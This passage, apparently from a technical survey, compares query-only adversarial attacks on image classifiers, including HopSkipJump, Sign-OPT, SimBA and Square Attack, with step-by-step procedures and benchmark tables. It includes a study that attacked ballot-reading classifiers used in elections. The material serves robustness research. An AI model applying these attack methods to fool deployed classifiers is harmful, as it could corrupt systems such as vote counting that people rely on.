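| 5 | 5.25 | right | 5.25 and 5.5 |
| 6 | 5.375 | wrong | 5.25 and 5.375 |

After six queries the attacker records 5.375, the upper end, because the label there is known to be wrong. After ten queries the interval is less than 0.01 wide. If the label changes back and forth along the ray, the search may find a later change instead of the first. The recorded distance is then too large, but the classifier still mislabels the picture at that distance.

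OPT estimates the gradient of g much as NES estimates the gradient of a score. It turns the direction θ slightly towards a random u, measures g again, and computes the slope [g(θ + hu) − g(θ)]/h for a small h. Each new value of g requires a binary search, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) attributes the high query count of such slopes to this.

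Sign-OPT, from 2019, replaces the binary search with a single query. If g(θ) is 5.3, the attacker turns to θ + hu and queries the picture at the same distance, 5.3. A wrong label means that the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so g has gone down. A right label means that g has gone up, at least if the ray crosses only once. The attacker records s = −1 or s = +1 accordingly, repeats this for q random directions and adds them up:

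v = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_q u_q.

Moving θ a little way against v should then reduce g.

Knowing only the sign of each slope costs surprisingly little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the case where the random directions are at right angles to one another. In a picture with d elements, the sign-based estimate captures on average

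(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d

of the gradient's squared length. Exact slopes would capture q/d. For 25 directions, the two values are 16.3/d and 25/d, so signs alone keep about 65% of what exact slopes would have given. The attacker must first spend some queries to reach the boundary, but from there each label is worth a good part of a score.

*RayS* (2020) does not use gradients. It measures perturbations in the L-infinity norm and considers only directions in which every element goes up or down by the same amount, because strong white-box attacks often produce such perturbations. The search starts with all elements going up. It flips the sign of the perturbation over the whole image, then over each half, then each quarter, and so on in smaller and smaller blocks. After each flip, it looks for the boundary in the new direction by binary search and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer.

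### Boundary gradients: finding which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJump and its successors work at one point on the boundary and estimate the normal there, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This is also the direction in which the margin changes fastest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate it by querying B pictures scattered at random around a boundary point b:

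normal ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(b + δu_i) · u_i.

Here each u_i is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The formula adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts the others.

Suppose a picture has two elements and the true normal is (0.8, 0.6). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to a wrong label. The directions (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1) lead to the right one, so their signs are flipped to give (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). The average of the four is (0.45, 0.35), which is almost parallel to the normal. Four samples usually give a less accurate estimate than this, and a real picture has far more elements, so HopSkipJump takes 100 samples in its first round and 100√t in round t.

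The binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side of the boundary, so more than half of the samples tend to get a wrong label. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average φ from each φ before summing, which reduces the noise when the samples are unevenly split.

In each round, the attack finds the boundary by binary search between the current picture and the original, estimates the normal there, and steps along it into the wrong-label region. The step length starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the round number, and the attack halves it until the label is wrong. The next binary search, from this new point towards the original, usually finds a boundary point closer to the original. The process settles where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. That point may be only a local minimum of the distance, and Chen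 and colleagues warn that targeted runs, which start from an arbitrary picture of the target class, can get stuck in a bad one.

Estimating the normals takes most of the queries. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers that give random answers, HopSkipJump stops halving the interval once it is d^(−3/2) times the distance. This takes 26 halvings for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Each round also uses at least 100 samples. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds, and 20,000 allows just over forty.

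This was enough to beat both earlier attacks by a wide margin. The table shows median L2 distances on a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet pictures from ten classes.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any wrong class | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | any wrong class | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | any wrong class | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
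| Boundary Attack | random target class | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | random target class | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | random target class | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

OPT does much better than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries and much worse at 20,000, so a comparison at a single query count could have favoured either. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's untargeted median distances against another ResNet were 0.56, 0.21 and 0.13 at the same three counts. On ImageNet, it took 10,000 to 15,000 queries to come close to the distance of 0.96 that Chen and colleagues quote for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. This comparison favours HopSkipJump, because the white-box attack had to reach a chosen class and HopSkipJump could reach any wrong one.

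Later methods use the normal differently. GeoDA, from 2020, treats the boundary as flat. Let R be the distance from the original image to the known boundary point, and α the angle between the line to that point and the normal. If the boundary is flat, its closest point to the original image lies along the normal at distance R·cos α. For R = 10 and α = 60°, that distance is 5. HopSkipJump would approach that point over several rounds.

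CGBA, from 2023, allows for a curved boundary. It draws a semicircle in the plane that contains the normal and the line from the original to the known boundary point, with that line as the diameter. A point on the arc at angle φ from the line is R·cos φ from the original, so every other point on the arc is closer to the original than the known one. The attack then searches the arc by bisecting the angle between a point with a wrong label and a point with the right one. If the boundary is flat, the label changes at φ = α, the point GeoDA would have chosen. If the boundary curves, GeoDA's point may get the right label, but the arc still crosses the boundary somewhere. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this crossing as guaranteed whatever the local curvature.

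### The two families in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues compares both families on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Its own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. The attack keeps the current direction θ and a second direction m, which accumulates past updates. In each round, it estimates the gradient of g at a look-ahead direction (1 − a)θ + a·m, with a between 0 and 1, instead of at θ, and uses the estimate to update both θ and m. A variant, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from surrogate models to the random directions.

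The table shows mean L2 distances, which a few hard images can raise well above the median. Any wrong class counted as a success. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network, and the Swin Transformer is a newer design.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
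| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| CGBA-H, a variant of CGBA | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone has mixed results. ARS-OPT beats Sign-OPT on Swin but trails it slightly on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries on. Momentum helps more in targeted attacks, where it cut the mean distance at 20,000 queries from 16.28 to 12.69 on Inception-v4 and from 19.95 to 6.96 on Swin. In untargeted attacks, using the surrogates or drawing the random directions from a space of only 9,408 dimensions helped more than momentum did. CGBA-H also searches a smaller space, so its lead over GeoDA does not come from the semicircle alone.

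Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of PARS-OPT converges at a rate of 1/T² over T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, and so has a single basin. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same picture, the runs converged to two different perturbations of similar size, which is some evidence against this assumption. The theorem may explain why momentum can help, but it doesn't show how fast the attack approaches the minimum distance for a real network.

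*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) builds on RayS by choosing between two directions without finding the boundary distance in either. The attacker tries both at the same perturbation size. If only one gets a wrong label, that direction is better. If both do, the attacker tries a smaller size, and if neither does, a larger one. The best size to try is the median of the likely boundary distances, because each direction then has an even chance of crossing the boundary, and only one crosses it half of the time. On average this takes two attempts, or four queries, compared with about ten queries for a binary search in RayS. The measured average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round.

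Wang and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per picture. Their attack stops as soon as it is within the budget, so they report success rates and query counts. The version that uses the median succeeded on at least 99.5% of pictures for every classifier. RayS was almost as successful, but it needed a median of 721 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 273 for the median version. OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump all had success rates below 43%.

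In targeted ray search, most directions never reach the target class at any distance. *GuidedRay* builds a direction from a picture of the target class by recording whether each element is higher or lower than in the original. On ImageNet, directions built this way reached the target 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions built from pictures of other classes. The attack rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to its reference picture to produce varied candidates, and tests each with one query. It then uses the block flips of RayS to refine the first candidate that reaches the target class.

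The results are again success rates within a fixed L-infinity budget. At 5,000 queries, *GuidedRay* reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on CIFAR-100, both with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.03. The best of five earlier attacks, Bounce, reached 69.5% and 26.1%. On ImageNet, GuidedRay's rate against a DenseNet-121 was 40.2%, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump and zero for RayS. The ImageNet budget was 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is four times the usual budget. GuidedRay's rate rose to 77.4% with 30 reference pictures instead of one, so much of the difficulty of a targeted attack lies in finding a good starting point.

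Latent geometric chords, the 2026 method by Khine and colleagues, moves CGBA's semicircular search into the compressed codes of an autoencoder. Decoding an altered code directly would produce a blurry picture, because the autoencoder loses fine texture. The attack therefore decodes both the altered code and the original's code, and adds only the difference to the original picture:

altered picture = x + G(z) − G(z₀),

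where G is the decoder, z₀ the code of the original and z the altered code. Texture lost in both decodings largely cancels out.

Khine and colleagues report that their targeted perturbations on a ResNet-50 were a sixth the size of those from the best earlier methods. At 5,000 queries, the altered pictures scored above 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1. For a single picture, z₀ is fixed, so the attack can search at most k dimensions. Khine and colleagues claim that using differences doubles this number to as many as 2k, but that bound applies to differences between any two codes. The improvement more likely comes from the preserved texture and the smaller search space.

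### Reading distance against queries

Papers on label-only attacks usually plot the median or mean distance against the number of queries. These plots don't show how confidence or misclassification changes with perturbation size, although the final distances, taken over many pictures, can be turned into a misclassification curve. The classifier is wrong about the altered picture from the first point on, and only the picture's distance from the original changes. If the attacker keeps the closest misclassified picture found so far, the curve never rises. All queries count equally in these plots, whereas in some later attacks queries that return certain answers count more heavily.

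The left end of such a plot depends far more on the starting picture than on the classifier. The Boundary Attack started from random noise, and its median perturbation size on ImageNet was 36.86 after 1,000 queries and still 31.95 after 5,000.

Every later point is an upper bound on the minimum distance, and often a loose one. At 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's median distance on a ResNet-50 was 2.71. When its inventors ran it to convergence on a ResNet-50, it reached 0.12. The two tests used different images, and the networks' weights may have differed too, but a gap of more than twenty times is too large for those differences alone to explain. The 2.71 figure was therefore a large overestimate of the change needed to fool the network.

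Combining several attacks tightens the bound only to the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, ran five attacks on ImageNet classifiers for 30,000 queries each and kept the smallest perturbation found for each picture. The average was 1.44 with all five attacks and 2.26 without DACES, their own new attack. DACES draws a population of perturbations from a normal distribution, favours the smallest ones that fool the classifier and refits the distribution to them. It belongs to neither family. The four established attacks had therefore all missed much smaller perturbations on many of the pictures, and a sixth attack might well find smaller ones still.

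The "consistency" in the title of Duwe and colleagues' paper means consistency across networks, on which earlier attacks do poorly. They summed distance over the whole run, weighted by query count, so lower totals are better. CGBA-H had the lowest total on a vision transformer, less than half that of DACES. But its total on a ResNet-50 was 3.5 times that of DACES, and it came last on average over seven ImageNet networks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CGBA-H was among the best attacks on both classifiers. A ranking of attacks based on one or two networks may therefore not hold on others.

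Results for the same attack also vary between papers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so it came within 0.05 on more than half of the pictures. Wang and colleagues gave it twice as many queries on a ResNet-50 and report that it came within 0.05 on only 12.7%. Different pictures probably don't explain this gap, but Wang and colleagues may have run the version that minimises L2, or used other settings. A new attack's lead over its baselines therefore depends partly on how well its authors ran those baselines.

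Much less is known about how much results vary when the same attack is repeated on the same picture. The ten repeats of the Boundary Attack ended at similar distances, but they covered only one picture. Duwe and colleagues averaged DACES results over ten random seeds, which makes the average more reliable but doesn't show the range for a single picture. ADBA makes no random choices, so it returns the same altered picture every time, and repeating it can't show whether a different search would have found a closer one.

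The final image from a distance-minimising attack is also a poor guide to confidence. The attack stops just past the boundary, where the true class and a rival are almost tied, each with a confidence of about one half or far less. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer has to perturb the image further, and can't tell how far from the predicted labels alone.

A near-tie is also fragile. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation on ResNet-50 amounts to a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels per element. Saving the image in an ordinary file rounds each element to a whole level, which would erase most of the perturbation and could restore the correct label.

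## From 2019: random search, and how confidence falls as the change grows

NES and Bandits-TD use their queries to estimate a gradient. From 2019, several groups instead used random search, which makes a random change to the image, queries the classifier on the result and keeps the change if the score improves. One of the first papers on the method also directly measures how confidence in the true class falls as the change grows.

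### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo and colleagues built their attack, SimBA, on the idea that an attacker who is close to the boundary doesn't have to be careful about the direction. The attacker chooses a step size e and a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The simplest set has one direction for each colour value in the picture. The attack then works like this:

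1. Query the picture and record the confidence in the true class.
2. Pick an unused direction q at random.
3. Add e·q to the picture and query it. If the confidence has fallen, keep the change and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, subtract e·q instead and query again. Keep this change if the confidence has fallen, and drop the direction if it hasn't.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the limit is reached.

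Each direction takes one or two queries, and the average was between 1.4 and 1.5.

SimBA never uses a direction twice, so the size of the perturbation is easy to work out. After T accepted steps, the perturbation is

δ = s₁e·q₁ + s₂e·q₂ + … + s_T e·q_T,

where each s is +1 or −1. Its squared L2 size is the sum over all pairs of terms:

‖δ‖² = Σ_i Σ_j s_i s_j e² (q_i · q_j).

The product q_i · q_j is 0 for two different directions, because they are at right angles, and 1 for a direction with itself, because its length is 1. Only the T terms with i = j remain, and each equals e². Therefore ‖δ‖² = T·e², and

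‖δ‖ = e·√T.

Guo and colleagues used a step size of e = 0.2, so 100 accepted steps give an L2 size of 2 and 400 steps give 4. The size is slightly smaller if the attack also clips values that leave the valid range. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same L2 size, but takes more queries.

In a variant, SimBA-DCT, each direction is a wave pattern that covers the whole picture. The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all.

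The table shows the results of untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures. LFBA is a low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack.

| Attack | Answer it reads | Average queries | Average L2 size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| OPT | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| LFBA | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| NES | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
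| Bandits-TD | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

SimBA-DCT averages 1,283 queries in the paper's table and 1,232 in its text, a difference too small to affect the ranking. A few hard images raise the averages for both SimBA and SimBA-DCT, whose medians are 944 and 582 queries respectively.

The NES row probably understates what NES can do. When Guo and colleagues ran NES with a random target class, it succeeded on 98.7% of pictures with an average of 20,614 queries. An untargeted attack is easier, so the untargeted run should have done at least as well. Its settings were presumably a poor fit.

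In targeted attacks, SimBA succeeded on every picture with an average of 7,899 queries and an L2 size of 9.53. SimBA-DCT took a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for SimBA, but had still failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries. Searching low frequencies is faster on most pictures but prevents success on a few, much as ZOO's coarse grid did.

Dividing the average size of the change, 3.98, by the step size, 0.2, and squaring the result suggests that SimBA accepts roughly 400 steps on average. In pixel space, each step changes one colour value by 51 brightness levels, so about 400 of the picture's 150,528 values change. The true average number of steps is probably higher, because the calculation squares the average size instead of averaging the squared sizes. For example, changes of size 2 and 6 take 100 and 900 steps, an average of 500, but their average size of 4 gives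 an estimate of 400.

Some pictures need a much larger change than the average. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) limited SimBA-DCT to an L2 size of 5 and 2,000 queries on a ResNet-50, and it succeeded on 87.0% of pictures. With the same size limit and 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 87.3%. Five times as many queries made almost no difference, so the size limit probably stopped most of the remaining attacks. At a step size of 0.2, an L2 size of 5 allows 625 accepted steps.

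Li and colleagues' attack, PPBA, also works with low frequencies, but changes many of them in each query. It counts how often raising, lowering or not changing each of 1,500 frequencies was part of a step that reduced the margin, and uses these success rates to set the odds for the next random step. More than 20% of PPBA's steps reduced the margin, compared with less than 20% for Bandits-TD. Under the L2 limit of 5, PPBA succeeded on 84.8% of pictures, slightly less often than SimBA-DCT, but averaged 430 queries instead of 604. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, PPBA succeeded on 96.6% of pictures, compared with 88.4% for SimBA-DCT.

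Before testing PPBA, Li and colleagues used a white-box attack to check that low-frequency perturbations could fool the classifier. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every picture both with and without the restriction to low frequencies, but the average L2 size of its perturbations was 2.06 with the restriction and 4.03 without it. A restriction cannot reduce the minimum distance, since the unrestricted attack could have used the same perturbations. The unrestricted attack's average perturbation was therefore at least about twice as large as necessary, even with full access to the gradient.

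### The measured confidence curve

Guo and colleagues also plotted how a ResNet-50's confidence in the true class changes along random directions. For each direction, they tried both signs at a range of step sizes and recorded the sign that lowered the confidence more.

On average, confidence fell almost linearly with the step size for both single pixels and low-frequency waves, and it fell more steeply for the waves. At least one of the two signs (adding or subtracting the change) lowered the confidence for 98% of the waves and 73% of the pixels. Along some directions, the confidence eventually rose again as the step grew.

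The average confidence falls partly because of how they chose the sign. For a small step, if adding q lowers the confidence, subtracting it usually raises the confidence by about as much. With a random sign, the two effects would nearly cancel and the average curve would be almost flat. The measured curve therefore shows the effect of a small change whose sign the attacker has tested, rather than the effect of random noise.

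A nearly straight line is also what calculus predicts for small steps. Let p be the confidence at the original picture, a its slope along q, and b its curvature. Then

p(x ± e·q) ≈ p ± e·a + ½·e²·b.

When e is small, the slope term dominates, and the better sign lowers the confidence by about e·|a|. Both signs raise the confidence if ½·e·b is larger than |a|. This can easily happen for a single pixel, whose slope may be close to zero, which would explain why neither sign worked for 27% of the pixel directions. A low-frequency wave changes many neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and the slopes of these pixels add up because they tend to agree.

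Guo and colleagues concluded that SimBA is not very sensitive to the choice of step size, and the plot supports this. The plot is much less informative about how large a change would fool the classifier, because it follows one direction at a time from the original picture, while a typical SimBA attack combines hundreds. It is also unclear how many pictures the plot is based on, because the paper refers to "an ImageNet validation sample" in one sentence and to random images in the next.

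### Square Attack: the full budget from the first query

A SimBA perturbation starts at zero and grows, while other random searches start at the largest permitted size and stay there. Earlier work had found that successful L-infinity perturbations tend to change every element by the full budget, either up or down. An attacker who treats this as a rule only has to choose the sign of each change.

A picture with 150,528 elements still has 2^150,528 possible sign patterns. Two attacks, Parsimonious and SignHunter, reduce this number by dividing the picture into large blocks whose elements share a sign. As Andriushchenko and colleagues describe them, both search for a good sign for each block, then divide the blocks into smaller ones and search again. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, who developed SignHunter, presented its search as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient. RayS uses similar blocks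 but relies only on the predicted labels.

Square Attack drops the fixed grid. In its L-infinity version, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose up or down at random and set the whole square to the original values plus or minus the full budget.
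3. Query the picture. Keep the new square if the margin has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

With a budget of 0.05, an element that was originally 0.60 is always either 0.55 or 0.65 during the attack. A new square can only switch it between these two values. (Elements near 0 or 1 may change by less, because the attack clips them to the valid range.)

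The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. The attack halves their area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and at four later points. After 8,000 queries they measure 3 by 3. This schedule assumes a limit of 10,000 queries and scales with the limit, so the squares shrink sooner in a run limited to 1,000 queries than in the first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run.

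Andriushchenko and colleagues changed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Every version fooled the classifier on every image, so the versions differed only in how many queries they needed.

| Shape of each change | Signs within the change | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
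| Scattered pixels | random for every element | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | random for every element | random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | random for every element | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

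Grouping the changed pixels into a square had the largest effect, cutting the mean from 339 to 73 when each channel had a single sign. The stripes mainly helped on easy pictures, since they more than halved the median but lowered the mean by only a fifth.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the advantage of squares through the filters of a convolutional network. Each filter covers a small square of pixels, and the attacker can change its output most by changing all of them. Suppose the filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker may change 36. The filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 4 × 4 = 16 positions, inside a 4 by 9 rectangle in 2 × 7 = 14, and inside a 2 by 18 rectangle in none. This argument covers only the first layer of the network and only the largest possible effect. It is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the attack also works on vision transformers, which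 don't use such filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a related random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the picture at such a point may still be classified correctly.

The next table compares the attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failures, Inception v3 | Mean and median queries | Failures, ResNet-50 | Mean and median queries |
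|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | 3.4% | 957 and 218 | 1.4% | 727 and 136 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 and 237 | not reported | not reported |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 and 95 | 0.1% | 129 and 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 and 24 | 0.0% | 73 and 11 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on a VGG-16 network, so the random stripes alone changed the label for at least half of the pictures. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it can also succeed on classifiers whose gradients mislead attacks that do.

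Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) got similar results in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, where they ran Square Attack on an Inception v3 with the same budget and 1,000 other pictures. It succeeded on 99.6% of them with an average of 221 queries. Their own attack, RIBA, trains a very small network during the attack to predict the margin for a given perturbation, and uses it to choose the next query. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries, Square Attack 147 and SimBA 233. Both RIBA and Square Attack succeeded on every picture.

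An L2 budget requires a different kind of step, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest. The L2 version of Square Attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and enlarges it in the other. If the perturbations in the two windows have L2 sizes of 3 and 4, the enlarged one can grow to √(3² + 4²) = 5 without changing the total. With an L2 budget of 5 on ResNet-50, this version failed on 0.7% of pictures, compared with 12.7% for SimBA-DCT. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA's small steps use little of the budget early. A poor step also stays in the perturbation, since no later direction can cancel it.

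### Lower confidence without a wrong label

SimBA reduces the confidence in the true class, whereas Square Attack reduces the margin. This choice can matter a lot when there are many classes. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack on a ResNet-50 with each objective, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of pictures when it reduced the margin, but on only 85.0% when it reduced the logarithm of the confidence.

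They attribute the failures to class drift. As the attack lowers the true class's probability, the freed probability spreads over many other classes, and none of them gains enough to become the top prediction.

For example, a classifier might give the true class a probability of 0.40, the strongest rival 0.10 and 50 other classes 0.01 each. The attacker can raise either the rival's logit by 1 or the logits of all 50 weak classes by 1 each.

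| Change | Confidence in the true class | Strongest rival | Margin in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Raise the strongest rival | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Raise the 50 weak classes | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

An attack that only minimizes confidence in the correct class would raise the scores of unlikely classes, which brings the image no closer to being misclassified. Minimizing the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival would raise the rival's score instead.

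Tariolle and Yger fixed the problem by letting the attack run for a few steps, picking the wrong class that then had the highest probability, and raising that probability for the rest of the attack. This increased SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70% in their main test, which used 100 images and a limit of 10,000 iterations. Picking a random wrong class instead reduced the success rate to 14%. Their method did not improve attacks that already used the margin.

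A confidence curve can therefore make a classifier look closer to failure than it is. In the example, confidence fell by almost half while the margin stayed the same.

### Three plots that look alike

A falling line in a paper on random search can show any of three things, depending on what is on the horizontal axis.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Size of the perturbation | Why the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|
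| Confidence along one direction | step size | grows | the change gets stronger |
| Confidence during a SimBA attack | accepted steps, or L2 size | grows with the square root of the steps | the change gets larger, and the attack rejects steps that raise confidence |
| Margin during a Square Attack | queries | stays at the budget | the search finds better patterns of the same size |

Confidence can never rise during a SimBA attack, because the attack keeps only steps that lower it. The shape of the curve depends on whether confidence is plotted against the number of steps or the L2 size of the perturbation. Suppose an attack takes 400 steps of size 0.2, and each step lowers the confidence by 0.001, taking it from 0.90 to 0.50. The plot against the number of steps is a straight line, while the plot against L2 size is a curve that starts out almost flat. At an L2 size of 2, half the final size,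 the attack has taken only 100 steps and the confidence is still 0.80.

The perturbation in a Square Attack has its full size from the first query, so changes in the margin during the attack don't show the effect of size. If the margin falls from 3 after one query to 0 after 200, the attack has used the other 199 queries to find a better arrangement of the same amount of change. An attacker with the gradient might have found that arrangement much sooner.

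None of these plots shows the average lowest confidence an attack can reach at each perturbation budget. A researcher could estimate it by running Square Attack separately at a series of budgets, modified to minimise confidence instead of the margin and to continue after the label changes. The standard version stops at the first wrong label, where confidence may still be well above the lowest value within the budget. The modified attack would still give only an upper bound at each budget, because the search can miss better perturbations.

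A limited search found no study up to 2026 that plots average confidence in the true class against the budget under a query-only attack. Researchers usually plot other quantities, as Zheng and colleagues do in their benchmark. They vary the budget, from 0.01 to 0.08, only for attacks that transfer from a surrogate model. They plot success rate against the number of queries for score-based attacks, and distance against the number of queries for label-only attacks.

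Applied work also tends to report labels. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, one of them, a transformer, had an accuracy of 50.0% under Square Attack, and 49.4% and 49.8% under the two label-only attacks, ADBA and RayS. With only two classes, the label changes where confidence crosses 0.5, so a confidence curve would be easier to interpret here than on ImageNet. The accuracy at one budget doesn't show whether the ballots still classified correctly were close to 0.5.

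Some papers give the confidence for single pictures. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) includes a picture from a Square Attack with a budget of 0.05 that the classifier labels "centipede" with a probability of 74.8%, which leaves at most 25.2% for the true class. This picture is well past the decision boundary, whereas distance-minimising attacks produce near-ties. A large square, or the stripes that Square Attack starts with, can move a picture far across the boundary in one query.

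### Why an average can fall smoothly

If someone did plot average confidence against the budget, the curve could decline smoothly even if confidence fell abruptly for each picture. Suppose five pictures each start with a confidence of 0.95 and drop to 0.05 within a very narrow range of perturbation sizes, the first around size 1, the second around size 2, and so on up to 5. The average would fall by only 0.18 around each of those sizes.

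| Perturbation size | Pictures that have dropped | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 2 of 5 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 | 3 of 5 | 0.41 |
| 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 0.23 |
| 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 |

Average confidence falls in a straight line as the perturbation grows, although the confidence for each picture drops suddenly. At size 2.5 the average is 0.59, but no picture has a confidence near that.

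In general, if confidence drops abruptly from a high value h to a low value l, and F(s) is the share of pictures that have dropped by size s, then

average confidence at s = h − (h − l)·F(s).

In this case the average confidence curve is the misclassification curve flipped vertically and rescaled. Its slope shows how the drops are distributed over the pictures, not how steep each one is. At the other extreme, every picture's confidence could fall slowly from 0.95 to 0.55. The average would fall just as far, but the classifier would still label every picture correctly.

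Confidence is likely to drop fairly sharply, because softmax confidence barely changes while the logit margin is large. With two classes and a margin that shrinks steadily from 10, confidence stays above 0.9 for nearly four fifths of the way to the decision boundary.

The plot by Guo and colleagues also shows an average, taken over directions. The average confidence falls in an almost straight line, but confidence along a single direction may not, and the curves for some directions clearly bent back up. A reader needs the curves for single pictures, or at least the spread around the average, to tell gradual drops from sudden ones.

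### Sparse changes, patches and strokes

Random search has also spread to attacks that can change a small part of the picture by any amount. Sparse-RS, from 2022, applies it to sparse perturbations, and its patch version, Patch-RS, searches for one connected patch. IMPACT, from 2025, uses an evolutionary search to combine several irregularly shaped patches. For these attacks, perturbation size is the share of the picture's area that changes, which is close to an L0 count of pixels.

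Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, build the perturbation from thin, straight strokes of a single colour, which look like scratches or pen marks. The attack has two phases:

1. To add a stroke, it tries 25 random positions, angles and colours, one query each, and keeps the one that gives the lowest confidence in the original label.
2. Once the strokes cover a set area, it stops adding them. It removes one stroke at a time, tries up to 25 replacements and accepts those that lower the confidence further.

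In the main untargeted tests, the strokes were 24 pixels long, with a width of one pixel for a nominal area of 1% and two pixels for 2%. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 21 of the wider strokes cover 2% if they don't overlap, and placing them takes about 525 queries.

The table shows untargeted success rates on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries. The results for the two earlier attacks come from the IMPACT paper, so the conditions were not identical.

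| Attack | ResNet-50, 1% of area | ResNet-50, 2% | ViT-B/16, 1% | ViT-B/16, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
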